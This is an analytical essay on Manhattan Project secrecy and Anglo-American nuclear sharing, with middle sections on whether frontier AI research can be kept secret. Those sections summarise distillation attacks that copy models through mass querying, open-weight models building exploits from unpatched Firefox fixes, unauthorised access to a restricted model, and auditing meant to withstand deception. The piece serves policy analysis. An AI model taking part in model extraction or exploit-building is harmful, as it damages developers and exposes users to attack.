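Secrecy worked much better against Germany, the enemy Groves's rules were first meant to keep out. British agents secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in August 1945, and most sounded astonished by the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the bomb had anything to do with uranium. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) also found an inquiry that German intelligence sent early in 1945 to an agent who was secretly working for the FBI. The Germans asked where the Americans were making heavy water but did not ask about enrichment, and they seemed unaware of the huge graphite reactors at Hanford.

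The project stayed secret from Germany partly because of German incompetence. Allied counter-intelligence had thoroughly compromised Germany's spy networks, and German scientists were so sure they were ahead that they hardly looked for evidence of an American project. They also missed a clue that the censorship had created. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody in the West was publishing on fission or citing his own work, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. Hahn had noticed the same silence, but there is no sign that he drew the same conclusion.

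Congress was easier to keep out, because its members usually agreed to stop asking. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the large project at Hanford. Stimson told him it was secret and asked him to drop the matter, which he did. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president. By then the government had spent most of the project's money, and the first bomb would be ready in little more than three months.

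Newspapers cooperated too. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of related subjects. The request was voluntary and did not always work. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran an article about a mysterious government town in New Mexico run by a "second Einstein", whom it named as Oppenheimer. Tens of thousands of people could see the plants going up, but their purpose largely stayed secret until Truman's announcement on 6 August 1945.

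The secrecy that kept out Congress and the public also limited debate inside the project. Roosevelt confined policy to a handful of officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss how the government should use the bomb. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because some of the best early thinking about atomic weapons came from scientists. A president could have asked for their advice without telling anyone new about the project, even if he meant to ignore what they said.

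### The cost of secret patents

There is little data on the drawbacks of compartmentalisation. Wartime patents are easier to study, because the government imposed secrecy on thousands of inventions and then lifted most of it at once. Under a law of July 1940, the Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret and could withhold the patent. Under an amendment a year later, violators faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and there was no appeal. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed applications could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it.

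Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports that the US Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders by mid-June 1945, or about one for every 25 patent applications. Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000. Officials cancelled nearly all the wartime orders on 30 November 1945, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

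Gross, an economist at Duke University, compared companies that had received many secrecy orders with companies that had received few. Those with many orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. Firms without government research contracts suffered most. They had no official customer for inventions they could not sell or discuss, whereas the contractors in Gross and Sampat's study had government funding.

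Later inventors also built less on patents that had been secret for longer. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 might be secret for only a few months. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, cites an earlier draft of Gross's study and reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940.

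But the orders did what the government wanted. Gross searched other patents and publications for the new technical terms in the titles of secret patents, and found that these terms rarely appeared in public until after the war.

He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945. His results therefore don't measure the harm secrecy did in atomic energy, where the government owned most of the inventions and there was no private market for secrecy to damage. The results apply better to a technology that companies are already selling.

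### The Smyth Report and Restricted Data

Groves knew he could not keep thousands of scientists silent after the war. He commissioned Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an official account of what they could discuss, so that anyone who said more would be breaking a clear rule. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth described the reactors, plutonium production and uranium enrichment methods, but left out implosion. The basic physics was already public, so he could explain it more freely than the chemistry and engineering. The resulting emphasis on physics probably encouraged the popular idea that the bomb was mainly the work of physicists.

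The Smyth Report helped Soviet scientists mostly by confirming what spies had told them. But the first printing contained a sentence about the poisoning problem that had stopped the first Hanford reactor. Officials removed it from the next printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, found the missing sentence, and realised the problem must be important.

By then everyone also knew that a bomb would work, which Ord counts among the most important secrets. Until Hiroshima, any government that started a bomb programme risked spending a fortune on something impossible. Stalin greatly expanded his programme soon after the bombing.

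Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in the McMahon Act of August 1946, which also ended most sharing with Britain and Canada. The act created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. Passing such data to another country in order to harm the United States carried a maximum penalty of death.

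Most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but the law treats Restricted Data as secret from the moment it exists until an official releases it. Lawyers call this "born secret". On its face, the rule applies even to a private citizen who works something out from published sources. The wartime rules had bound people who worked for the project or had agreed to cooperate with it, but the new law had no such limit and no end date.

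The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave companies more access to information about civilian reactors but kept the category of information that is "born secret", meaning classified as soon as it exists. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order that stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb for about six months. The writer said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows information to be born secret.

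## Could frontier AI research be kept secret?

Even with a spy's perfect drawing of the implosion bomb, Soviet engineers still had to build the plants needed to make one. Someone who copies a frontier model's weights needs only enough compute to run the model, which is far less than the developer used to train it. This makes weights the most tempting thing to steal, but AI developers also have other secrets, which leak in different ways.

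| Secret | How a rival could get it | What the rival would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hacking, a disloyal employee, or the developer's own decision to release them | Compute to run the model |
| Algorithmic secrets | Staff who change employer, gossip, publication, hacking or independent discovery | Compute and skilled people to train a model |
| Training data | Theft, the same suppliers, or imitation of the model's answers | Compute and a training method |
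| The fact of a new capability | A product launch, published test results or a leak | Everything else |

Algorithmic secrets are more like the bomb drawing, because they are useless without a data centre. They are also harder to guard than weights, since every researcher who worked on a method remembers it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that researchers often move from the richest developers to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

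A rival can also work out a method without help from an insider. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information about it. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough encourages rivals to put more effort into matching it, because they now know it is possible. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly led Stalin to put more effort into building a Soviet bomb.

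The bombing of Hiroshima made the atomic bomb public, but an AI developer can keep a new capability secret for a while. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed in its own risk report that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

A company that sells access to its model exposes it to imitation. A rival can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, though about 4 billion are enough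 to distil a capable reasoning model.

Such copies are usually worse than the original. On a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the largest of four copies 62.1 per cent and the smallest 33.8 per cent. A developer could prevent this kind of copying by keeping its best model off the market, but it would lose the customers who pay for the research, a problem Groves did not face because the Manhattan Project did not depend on sales.

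### How far behind are the open models?

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026, on an index that combines many capability tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open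 models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap grew again.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers tune their models to do well on public tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, also found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was well behind the best closed models.

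A short gap could have causes other than theft. DeepSeek has invented useful methods of its own, and its researchers can read the same papers as everyone else. Imitation, which doesn't require stealing weights, explains some of the rest. The gap is also a poor measure of security because it runs from one public release to another. If a company keeps a model private for six months before selling it, its real lead is six months longer than the measured gap. A long gap would not prove that the secrets were safe either, since a government that stole a model's weights would have little reason to publish them.

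### How well do the companies guard their work?

In a 2024 report for the think tank RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for model weights. By one estimate, in the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the frontier companies are at about level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the best-resourced states. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but Anthropic had been trying to control who could use this one.

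Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company wants to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its model weights, but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside, would be feasible within one or two years. By October its engineers had built prototypes to see how much isolation would slow their work, and they planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. They had spent less effort on matching physical security. The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it leaves some details out of the public version to avoid helping attackers, which will make it hard for outsiders to judge how much the improvements are worth.

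According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety policy, the company will accept help from national security agencies and cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible". This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that companies cannot provide such protection alone.

Other companies make similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists protecting model weights among their shared elements. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, finds in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Most of what the public knows about security at these companies therefore comes from the companies themselves.

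### Would secrecy buy time for safety?

Soviet spies obtained the key ideas of the American and British bomb programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Ord argues that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's should expect leaks at a similar rate. He thinks this counts against a plan some people have suggested, in which a developer first builds more powerful AI and then, just before it reaches AGI, uses its lead over rivals to work on safety. With rivals just behind, the developer would have almost no time for that work. On this argument, researchers should work on safety alongside capability from the start.

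Ord considers the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this well, perhaps because it already had spy networks and could recruit communists who believed in its cause. He partly accepts this, but replies that belief in open technology might motivate leakers today.

His argument is weaker when it moves from leaked ideas to a close rival. By his own dates, the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States, even with excellent spies. The need for compute could cause a similar delay in AI. Epoch AI points out that a rival who understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model, and supposes that this takes three months. The rival would then be at least five months behind if the method leaked after two months, and 27 months behind if it leaked after two years. A rival with a tenth of the compute might take longer or end up with a weaker model.

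All of this time disappears if the rival steals the weights. A developer might therefore accept that its ideas will leak and concentrate on guarding the weights, which sit on a limited number of machines. But Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat both problems as unsolved, asking how developers could strongly secure weights and, separately, algorithmic secrets.

A few months would be enough for some safety work. AISI regards the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. But defenders also have to get their fixes to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

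Other safety work has no known finishing date, and nobody can promise to learn how to control a superintelligent system in five months, or in 27. The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was and be willing to slow down. Barnett and Scher list keeping a lead over other countries among the main difficulties of an American national project, and treat measuring that lead as an open question. Ord probably underestimates how much time good security could provide, but his advice still holds, because a developer that postpones safety work is relying on a lead whose length it cannot know.

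### Can the government classify private research?

A company can keep its own methods secret and use contracts to bind its employees to secrecy. The government can classify work that it owns or controls, including work that contractors do for it. The legal difficulty begins when the government wants to stop a private researcher from publishing.

Mark and Scher argue that a system for classifying private AI research would be a "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens instead of a punishment afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might manage this for a paper with working instructions for a biological weapon, but a paper on training models 20 per cent more cheaply would be much harder to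 suppress, even if it mattered more to a rival in the long run.

Model weights probably have less free-speech protection than research. The closest precedent Mark and Scher discuss is a 1990s dispute over Snuffle, an encryption program whose author wanted to publish it without an export licence. A federal district court treated the software as speech. The appeals court excluded object code, the form of a program meant for machines, which it did not consider expressive. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding, but weights look more like object code than like an academic paper. Mark and Scher therefore think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models if developers had fair procedures for challenging a refusal.

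Either system would require a new law from Congress. The Atomic Energy Act is the obvious model, but in 1946 the government already owned nearly all the secrets the act covered, whereas companies and universities own most AI research. A centralised AI project would avoid part of the problem, because its staff could agree to secrecy when they joined. Those agreements would not bind anyone else, though, and an American law would not stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing the same idea.

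### Who could check a secret project?

AI developers already ask the public to take a lot on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposes giving outside auditors secure access at four levels, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

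Security clearances could help with this, because a developer might show a cleared reviewer training records and weights that it would never publish. But the government would choose who received a clearance, and a reviewer who found a flaw could discuss it only with other cleared people. The public could not tell whether the reviewers were satisfied or managers had overruled them. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines a third-party evaluation as one by an organisation distinct from the developer. If the government ran the project, a team from another federal agency would barely meet that definition.

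Publication also lets more people look for mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic released a long risk report, and most news coverage focused on its estimate of the danger from misaligned AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* focused instead on an eleven-month failure in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic had disclosed the failure, but it took an outside reader to argue that this was the most serious thing in the report. At Oak Ridge, the officers who decided what workers needed to know did not understand the danger from uranium in solution, and a small group of cleared reviewers could have similar gaps in their knowledge.

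Anthropic has tried to give outsiders more access without publishing everything. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company also promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how they would stay independent. A government project could adopt similar rules and publish its reviewers' objections with the technical details removed. Other scientists could then judge some of the reasoning, but they could not repeat the tests if the model never left a secure site.

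## How did Britain and the United States come to share the bomb project, and why did the sharing end?

The McMahon Act cut Britain off, even though British scientists had convinced the Americans that a bomb was possible. Three years earlier, Roosevelt had promised Churchill in writing that the two countries would work on it together. Britain had little left to bargain with by then, and Churchill got the promise mostly by pressing Roosevelt in person. The promise helped Britain much less after the war, partly because few people in Washington had agreed to it or even knew about it.

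### Britain turns down a joint project

In the autumn of 1940 the scientific adviser Henry Tizard took many of Britain's military secrets to Washington, and one of his party, the physicist John Cockcroft, told the Americans what the MAUD Committee had found so far. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) calls the mission a rare example of unconditional sharing between countries. Churchill had been reluctant that summer to share British science without "something very definite in return", by which he meant that the United States should move much closer to entering the war.

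A year later, on 11 October 1941, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that they coordinate the work or even run it jointly. Bush had brought Roosevelt the British findings two days earlier. Churchill took two months to reply, and said little more than that he and his advisers were considering the proposal.

The British thought they were ahead, and in theory they were. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, also had a strategic objection. In *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Brown recounts Cherwell's warning that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much Cherwell trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy".

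Cherwell's fear was reasonable, but Britain could do nothing about it. A year after the MAUD report, it did not have the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant. In the summer of 1942, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British bomb programme (Tube Alloys), told Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Lee considers Churchill's slow reply to Roosevelt one of Churchill's graver mistakes, because Britain never again had the chance of a nearly equal partnership.

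In June 1942 Churchill visited Roosevelt and proposed that they pool their information and share the results equally. He left believing that Roosevelt had agreed. They wrote nothing down, and the International Churchill Society (2013) notes that this allowed the Americans in charge of the project to be unaware of the policy, or pretend to be.

### The Americans restrict exchange

By the end of 1942 the Army was about to build factories, and Conant wanted to settle what the British could see. In a letter to Bush on 14 December, he argued that the only good reason to give an ally military secrets was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing uranium-235 or plutonium, so American knowledge of how to make them would not help it against Germany. Conant expected the British to be displeased and thought Canada might hold back heavy water or uranium ore in response, but he considered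 these risks acceptable. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, adds that Conant and Bush also suspected Britain wanted the information for its scientific and commercial position after the war, a reason Conant left out of the letter.

Two days later Bush asked Roosevelt for a ruling, in a letter now in the National Security Archive's collection (1942). He pointed out that Britain had no large-scale programme at home and was moving some of its scientists to Canada. In a note added afterwards, he warned that the British would "undoubtedly object" if exchange did not extend to plants and production. Roosevelt approved Bush's recommendations, and in January 1943 American officials drew up a memorandum that limited exchange with Britain and Canada to areas where their help would benefit the project.

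In a telegram of 16 February 1943, Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the War Department was asking for news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (*Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). The State Department's *List of papers* records four more messages from Churchill to Hopkins about Tube Alloys by 1 April. Hopkins was still promising an answer in mid-April.

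On 25 May Hopkins brought Bush and Cherwell together in Washington. By most accounts Cherwell admitted that Britain wanted the information to make its own bomb after the war, which confirmed Bush's suspicion that the dispute was not mainly about beating Germany. Roosevelt and Churchill probably discussed it that evening. But Roosevelt apparently did not learn what Cherwell had said until 24 June, according to an editorial note to *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m* (Bush, 1943). Until then, he was dealing with Churchill on the matter without the facts that his adviser thought decisive.

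In July Roosevelt told Bush to renew the full exchange of information with the British. Bush was in London with Stimson at the time, and Churchill pressed his case there. According to a history on the website of OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific documents, Churchill argued that Germany or Russia might win the race and use the bomb for blackmail unless Britain and America worked together. He also offered to give up any claim to commercial profits.

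Anderson then went to Washington and worked out with Bush the rules for exchanging information. Churchill's draft also covered political and postwar matters. Bush later recalled, in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, that he had recommended the wartime exchange to Roosevelt but expressly said he was not advising on the rest. Roosevelt therefore signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August without Bush's advice on its broadest promises, including the one that gave Britain a say over using the bomb.

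Lee believes Roosevelt agreed in return for Churchill accepting an American commander for the Normandy landings. The agreement's text doesn't mention this bargain, and Roosevelt had already ordered exchange to resume a month earlier, so the trade may have been looser than Lee suggests.

### The five clauses

Roosevelt and Churchill first explained that pooling British and American "brains and resources" would produce a bomb sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources needed for the war. They then made five promises, which Atomic Archive prints in full.

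They would never use the bomb against each other. This cost neither of them anything in 1943.

In the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States agreed not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. This clause, which had no end date, gave Churchill a veto over a weapon that the Americans were building and paying for, and gave the Americans the same veto over any British bomb.

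Britain and the United States agreed that neither would give information about the work to anyone else without the other's consent. This ruled out telling the Soviet Union, then an ally of both, or the French.

Churchill disclaimed any British interest in the project's commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". If a British company wanted to build a power station after the war using what British scientists had learned in America, the president would decide whether it could, and on what terms. Churchill made this concession to counter one of Bush and Conant's main suspicions, that Britain was after profit.

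The fifth clause set up the Combined Policy Committee. Stimson, Bush and Conant represented the United States, Field Marshal Sir John Dill and the minister J. J. Llewellin represented Britain, and Howe represented Canada. They were to agree on the work in the two countries, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. The text contains no rule for breaking a tie between the three Americans and the other three members, but their governments kept the final say.

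The same clause set different rules for different kinds of information:

| Information | Who could receive it |
|---|---|
| Everything about the project | Committee members and their immediate technical advisers |
| Scientific research and development | People in the two countries working on the same part of the field |
| Design, construction and operation of large plants | Whoever the committee approved under "ad hoc arrangements" that would speed up the work |

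### How Groves used the wording

Conant had warned in December that the line between research and development was "nebulous", because the same people often did both. Roosevelt and Churchill grouped research with development but separated both from the plants, and this new line was no easier to follow. An engineer designing a barrier for the gaseous diffusion plant, for instance, was doing research and plant design at once.

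Groves was not a member of the committee, but he ran the plants and controlled the information. His biographer Norris argues in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the phrase "ad hoc arrangements" gave Groves grounds to withhold it. If a British visitor asked how a factory worked, Groves could say that no arrangement covered the question, or that the answer would not speed up the project. The rule about working on the same part of the field also helped him, because Britain had no reactors and few British scientists could claim to need what the Americans knew about running them.

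The British saw almost nothing of Hanford, though James Chadwick, the head of their mission, visited once. But they learned a good deal about plutonium at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's scientists discussed their work with each other. Norris also describes how Groves showed the British a progress report he had just sent to Roosevelt. The scale of the American effort staggered them, and they no longer believed that Britain was ahead.

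The British had accepted wording that made their access depend on what would produce a bomb fastest, and an official who honestly believed they could add little to the plants could refuse them in good faith. It would therefore be unfair to say that Groves simply broke the agreement, but he also disliked the British and wanted to tell them as little as possible. Both governments had described the agreement as one for full collaboration, yet it depended heavily on how a hostile official chose to interpret it.

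### What the British contributed

The British mission to Los Alamos never had more than about 30 scientists. According to Lee, almost a third of its long-term members, including Peierls and Frisch, led research groups. Frisch's experiments helped establish how much enriched uranium the uranium bomb needed. William Penney, an expert on waves, calculated the effects of the blast and was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese targets. Other British scientists, under Oliphant, worked with Lawrence at Berkeley on electromagnetic enrichment.

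American judgements of the British mission's work vary widely. In August 1945 Groves wrote to Chadwick of the mission's "great contributions to the success of our project". The project's official history called the British technical and engineering contribution "practically nil", and in his 1963 memoir Groves described Britain only as helpful. The judgements may differ partly because the writers were assessing different kinds of work. British physicists did important work on the bomb but had little part in building the factories. Most of the money went into those factories, and Groves let few of the British physicists into them.

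Lee concludes that even without British help, the United States would have built a bomb before Germany, but questions whether it would have been ready by August 1945. This seems about right, though nobody can say how long the delay would have been.

The mission also included the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, so Conant had been right that sharing would make secrets harder to keep. But keeping the British out would not have stopped all the leaks, since Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied for the Soviets, were American.

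### Canada's part

Canada supplied uranium from the Eldorado company's mine at Great Bear Lake and refined ore at Port Hope, Ontario. It also produced heavy water in British Columbia. The Americans contracted for so much of Eldorado's uranium that little was left for the British. The Canadian government bought the company in 1944.

Canada also took in the British team working on heavy-water reactors. It paid for a laboratory in Montreal, where British, Canadian and refugee French scientists worked from the winter of 1942–43. The British team had moved there to be closer to the Americans, but the January restrictions cut it off from them almost as soon as it arrived. For more than a year the laboratory had too little uranium, heavy water or information to do much.

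The Quebec Agreement gradually improved cooperation. In April 1944 the Combined Policy Committee approved a heavy-water reactor, which the Canadians built at Chalk River, Ontario. Groves still limited what he shared. He let the Montreal laboratory have uranium that had been through an American reactor, but not the American method for extracting plutonium from it, so the chemists there had to develop their own. A small reactor at Chalk River started in September 1945, the first outside the United States, and a much larger one followed in 1947.

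Canada came out of the war with uranium, trained scientists and a reactor programme, but it decided not to build bombs. It had a seat on the committee and did not always side with Britain. According to Arneson, the Canadian member supported the Americans in the argument over postwar sharing in April 1946.

### French scientists and the bombing of Japan

Several of the scientists in Montreal had worked with Joliot-Curie in Paris before the war. Two of them, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, had escaped to Britain in 1940 with most of the world's heavy water. They had made patent arrangements with the British government that also affected France's rights. Groves later complained that when the British promised at Quebec to keep information from third parties, they had not told the Americans about these commitments.

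After the Allies liberated Paris, Halban asked to see Joliot-Curie. Anderson thought a refusal might push Joliot-Curie, who was a communist, towards the Soviet Union. He had the consent of the American ambassador in London, but not of Groves, and Halban went to Paris in November 1944. Halban told Joliot-Curie something about the work, and Groves treated the visit as a breach of the Quebec Agreement.

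Both sides had a case. Under the third clause Britain needed American consent, and an ambassador who knew little about the project probably could not give it. But the British had obligations to the French, and Joliot-Curie already understood enough to start his own programme. The Combined Policy Committee existed partly to settle such questions, but Anderson acted first and Groves found out afterwards. The Americans did not let Halban leave North America for a year.

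Britain gave its consent under the clause much more smoothly when the Americans were ready to use the bomb. The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the test in New Mexico. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, who had replaced Dill, announced the British government's agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan. He added that Churchill might want to discuss it with Truman in Berlin. The committee took note and went on to other business.

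The minutes record no British conditions on targets, dates, warnings or the number of bombs. Churchill later wrote that nobody on the British side had seriously questioned using the bomb. The Americans asked, and his government had a formal say, so the clause worked as written. It was never tested in a case where the United States wanted to use the bomb and Britain objected.

At the same meeting, Stimson raised the question of what to tell Stalin, since the third clause also covered disclosures to him. Stimson had advised Truman that if the talks in Berlin went well, Truman might tell Stalin that the work was making good progress but refuse to give details.

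### Buying up the uranium

Britain had more to offer in uranium. The richest known deposit was in the Belgian Congo. The British owned about 30 per cent of the company that mined it, and Belgium's wartime government was in London. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust, under the Combined Policy Committee, to buy uranium and thorium, another metal that can be used to make nuclear fuel. The two countries shared the costs equally.

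Groves, who chaired the trust, wanted to control every source of raw materials he could find. The committee confirmed this policy in December 1945, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. Groves told its members that he hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. The trust was also trying to gain control of Portugal's uranium, and had stopped the mining of thorium-bearing sands in the Indian state of Travancore while the British negotiated there.

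Groves had to find an unusual way to pay for ore from the Congo. The seller wanted a "gold clause", which ties the price to gold and so protects the seller if the currency loses value, but American law did not allow one. Britain therefore accepted the clause for its half of the bill, and the United States paid 15 per cent extra on its half. The two governments agreed to treat these obligations as equal.

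The trust kept ore from other countries but not from the Soviet Union. Groves told the committee that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits on Soviet territory, and the committee also heard that using the low-grade ones would require "a revolution in extraction technique". The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than four years later, with help from uranium it had taken from Germany.

The trust had a more lasting benefit for Britain. In July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new ore equally for the time being. Britain had no large reactors running, so its share piled up unused while the Americans ran short. The unused ore gave Britain something to trade in a partnership where the United States supplied almost everything else.

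### The promise at Hyde Park

Churchill knew the Quebec Agreement left Britain's position after the war unclear. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short note. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to negotiate international control. They thought the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration", be used against Japan. They also agreed that full collaboration for both military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

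Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Niels Bohr's idea of telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, which he hoped would prevent an arms race. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) points to Churchill's immense distrust of Bohr. The two leaders called for an inquiry into Bohr's activities to make sure he did not leak anything.

A few days later, Roosevelt told Bush in front of a British representative that he favoured complete exchange with Britain after the war. Bush wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he was "very much embarrassed". He thought that close collaboration with Britain alone, without considering the rest of the world, could do harm, but he did not feel able to say so in front of the British representative. Roosevelt mentioned his discussions with Churchill, but Bush did not receive the text of the note.

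Brown says that Roosevelt never disclosed the Hyde Park note to any member of his government, though a marginal note on the British copy records that Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, received a copy to pass to Cherwell. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials responsible for the bomb did not have an authenticated text. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers, thinking "Tube Alloys" had to do with ships. Stimson had to ask the British for a copy, and Churchill sent him a photograph that a trusted officer had flown out (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

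### What did "full and effective" mean?

Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister, met Truman and Mackenzie King in Washington in November 1945. On 16 November all three signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They left the details to the Combined Policy Committee, which planned to replace the whole Quebec Agreement, including Britain's commercial concession.

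The negotiations soon ran into trouble over Article 102 of the new United Nations Charter, which requires members to register their treaties. The UN then publishes them. The American negotiators said that a new agreement would therefore have to become public, just as they were proposing international control of atomic energy. A private nuclear partnership would have looked bad beside that proposal. The British suggested recording the new terms only in the committee's minutes, but the Americans said this would still change the Quebec Agreement and need registering.

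Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. American officials worried about putting such plants in a country so exposed to attack, and they were reluctant to help another country, even a friendly one, produce bomb material.

Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and now deserved help catching up. He complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on uranium, which benefited them, but not to share information that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the text he had signed covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him it would oblige the United States to help Britain design and run plutonium reactors, and that he would not have signed it if he had been told.

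Attlee's complaint about one-sided cooperation was fair, but "voluntarily" gave Britain too much credit, because Anderson had concluded in 1942 that Britain could not build the plants in wartime even if it wanted to. Truman's interpretation was hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "full", though it resembled the Quebec Agreement. In that agreement, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised "full and effective" exchange only for research and development and had treated plants separately.

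### Congress closes the door

As introduced, Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned that Canada had discovered a Soviet spy ring. One of its members, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had worked at the Montreal laboratory. Brown traces the growing caution in Congress through one section heading, which changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

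McMahon and his colleagues wrote these restrictions without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to reports they had been free to read. Lee discusses a recent argument that historians exaggerate the importance of the Act, since it mainly gave legal force to restrictions that Groves and others already applied. The timing supports this view, because talks had broken down in the spring, months before the Act became law in August. But after the Act, a president could no longer order his officials to share more, as Roosevelt had in 1943, unless Congress changed the law.

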